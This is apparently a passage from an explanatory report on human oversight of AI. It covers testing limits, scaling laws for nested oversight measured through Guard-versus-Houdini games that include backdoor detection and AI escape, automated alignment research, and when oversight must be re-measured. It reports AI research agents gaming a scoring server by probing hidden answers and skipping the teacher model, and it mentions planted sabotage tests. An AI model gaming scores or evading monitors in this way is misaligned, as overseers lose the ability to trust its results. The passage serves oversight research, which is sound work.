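A low error rate doesn't rule out new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to calculate, during testing, an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. Testing can stop once this limit falls below a threshold set in advance. The threshold only covers how likely a new failure is, so people still have to consider how much damage it might do.

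### Withholding approval

Refusing approval is the right choice when nobody can tell good work from bad and a single mistake could do great harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on further training during use to keep an AI's error rate low. Its argument does not hold where even a few errors would cause serious damage, because the harm would happen before the training could correct the AI.

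The consequences of withholding approval depend on what replaces the AI. As deVadoss points out, a regulator who counts only failures will always prefer to withdraw a system that fails more often than its replacement, however expensive the replacement is. Suppose 5% of reports issued with the AI are faulty, compared with 2% from a fully manual process, and each faulty report causes £100,000 of damage. Withdrawing the AI prevents an average of £3,000 of damage per report. That is worthwhile only if manual work adds less than £3,000 to the cost of a report, including any harm to patients from waiting longer. The decision can turn out badly if the manual process is slower or less accurate than expected, so the service should keep recording delays and errors in that process too.

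### How the gap changes as AI improves

Better tools mostly close the throughput, memory and search parts of the gap, so judgment tends to make up more of what is left. The AI's errors change as well. In this invented example, reviewers catch 90% of plain errors, such as wrong prices, and 20% of subtle ones:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors in 1,000 reports | 150 | 20 |
| Subtle errors in 1,000 reports | 50 | 40 |
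| Errors caught | 145 | 26 |
| Correction rate | 73% | 43% |
| Errors missed | 55 | 34 |

Fewer errors get through with the new model, although the correction rate has fallen sharply. The reviewers are no worse than before, but they now contribute less, and they can't see most of the remaining errors.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight declines as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

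1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) ÷ 400))

Each model also had a general score, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other models. The researchers assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and eventually levels off.

They used the fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

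| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the least reassuring, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In the code game, greater ability helped the attackers more than the Guards. If these differences hold outside the games, an organisation should prefer forms of oversight in which a more capable overseer gains more than a more capable opponent.

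These percentages are poor forecasts for real overseers, though the general decline is more believable than any particular number. No people played, the researchers told the models to deceive, and the games were much simpler than real work. The calculation also assumes that skill never levels off, that the steps are independent, and that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once someone has successfully overseen it.

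### AI systems that do oversight research

AI may also help improve oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to work out how to train a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people overseeing an AI more capable than they are. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, which applies the share-closed formula to models. A score of 1 means the strong model did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

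Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on other tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while their second-best made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, they found no clear improvement.

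The agents benefited greatly from a server that scored every attempt, but they also found ways to cheat. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. People had to find and disqualify such entries, test the methods on new data, and judge whether the ideas made sense. Wen and colleagues say this took far less time than inventing the methods would have, but they expect agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

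In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect safety score. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

The agents tried 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. Each agent therefore had to explain its method in a short paper before seeing the result, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. A later search flagged 39 methods as cheating. The agents, the code monitor and the check that confirmed the flagged cases all used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a shared blind spot could have hidden other cases. People still chose the safety tests and inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test before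 the agents could use it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect more trouble with research that has no such score. If training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, most of the errors that survive will be ones reviewers don't notice. Studies by copies of one model may also share a false assumption, so a large body of evidence can be weaker than it looks.

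### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues use "oversight gap" to mean the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It differs from a gap in accuracy because it can grow while reviewers remain just as accurate. Suppose a team can properly review 30 AI-written experiments a month, and the number it receives rises from 20 to 100. Each month, 70 experiments will go without proper review.

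Automation could also narrow this gap by making fewer errors, keeping better records or giving researchers more time to review. To find out whether the gap is widening or narrowing, Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how many AI outputs later prove defective and how much review each output received. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the need for oversight is probably growing. They also suggest instructing an AI to sabotage test projects and counting how often the company's checks catch the sabotage.

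### Whether people should stay in the decision

Suppose an AI judge is right on 96% of reports and the best-equipped reviewers on 85%. Like experts who overrule a formula, the reviewers would raise accuracy only if more than half of their overrides were right. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) support human oversight but accept that people miss errors and introduce their own errors and biases. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for harm they can't prevent.

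On the other side, they describe people as a safeguard against the risks that technical measures leave, and as the ones to decide whether an outcome is just. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems for similar reasons. AI systems also share blind spots, so a person who is less accurate than the judge may still catch errors that every AI system misses. The 96% figure also comes from cases where somebody could establish the right answer, and the judge may do worse on others.

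The case for accuracy is strong when the decisions are routine and resemble the ones in the audit. For those decisions, a person who approves each report adds little except delay. The case is much weaker for deciding what the service wants, handling unfamiliar cases or stopping the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between checking individual outputs and watching how a system performs over many cases. People could move towards the second role as judges improve, but they would still need practice at individual cases. The service could have its reviewers decide a random 5% of reports without seeing any AI verdict, which would keep up their skills and provide an independent check on the judge.

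### When to measure again

A measurement stops being valid when something that produced it changes. According to deVadoss, a claim about an AI's failure rate covers one exact configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and memory. In oversight, the configuration also includes the people and the task.

| What has changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| The AI model, its instructions or its tools | The AI's own accuracy, the reviewers' correction rate and the AI judge's two pass rates |
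| The task or the mix of cases | All scores, including the specialists' |
| The reviewers' tools or deadline | The reviewers' scores with and without each tool |
| The staff, or how much practice they have had | The reviewers' scores with and without each tool |
| The AI judge | Its two pass rates and the errors it shares with the AI it judges |

Practice belongs in the table because the Google DeepMind raters no longer measurably benefited from quotations once they had it.

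The service should also set an expiry date, such as one year, because routine monitoring may be too slow to reveal a change. In one test in *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% shift in the relation between cases and right answers only 11.3% of the time. If a new model arrives before the service can repeat its tests, the service should keep using the old model or have specialists review the new model's reports until the results are in.
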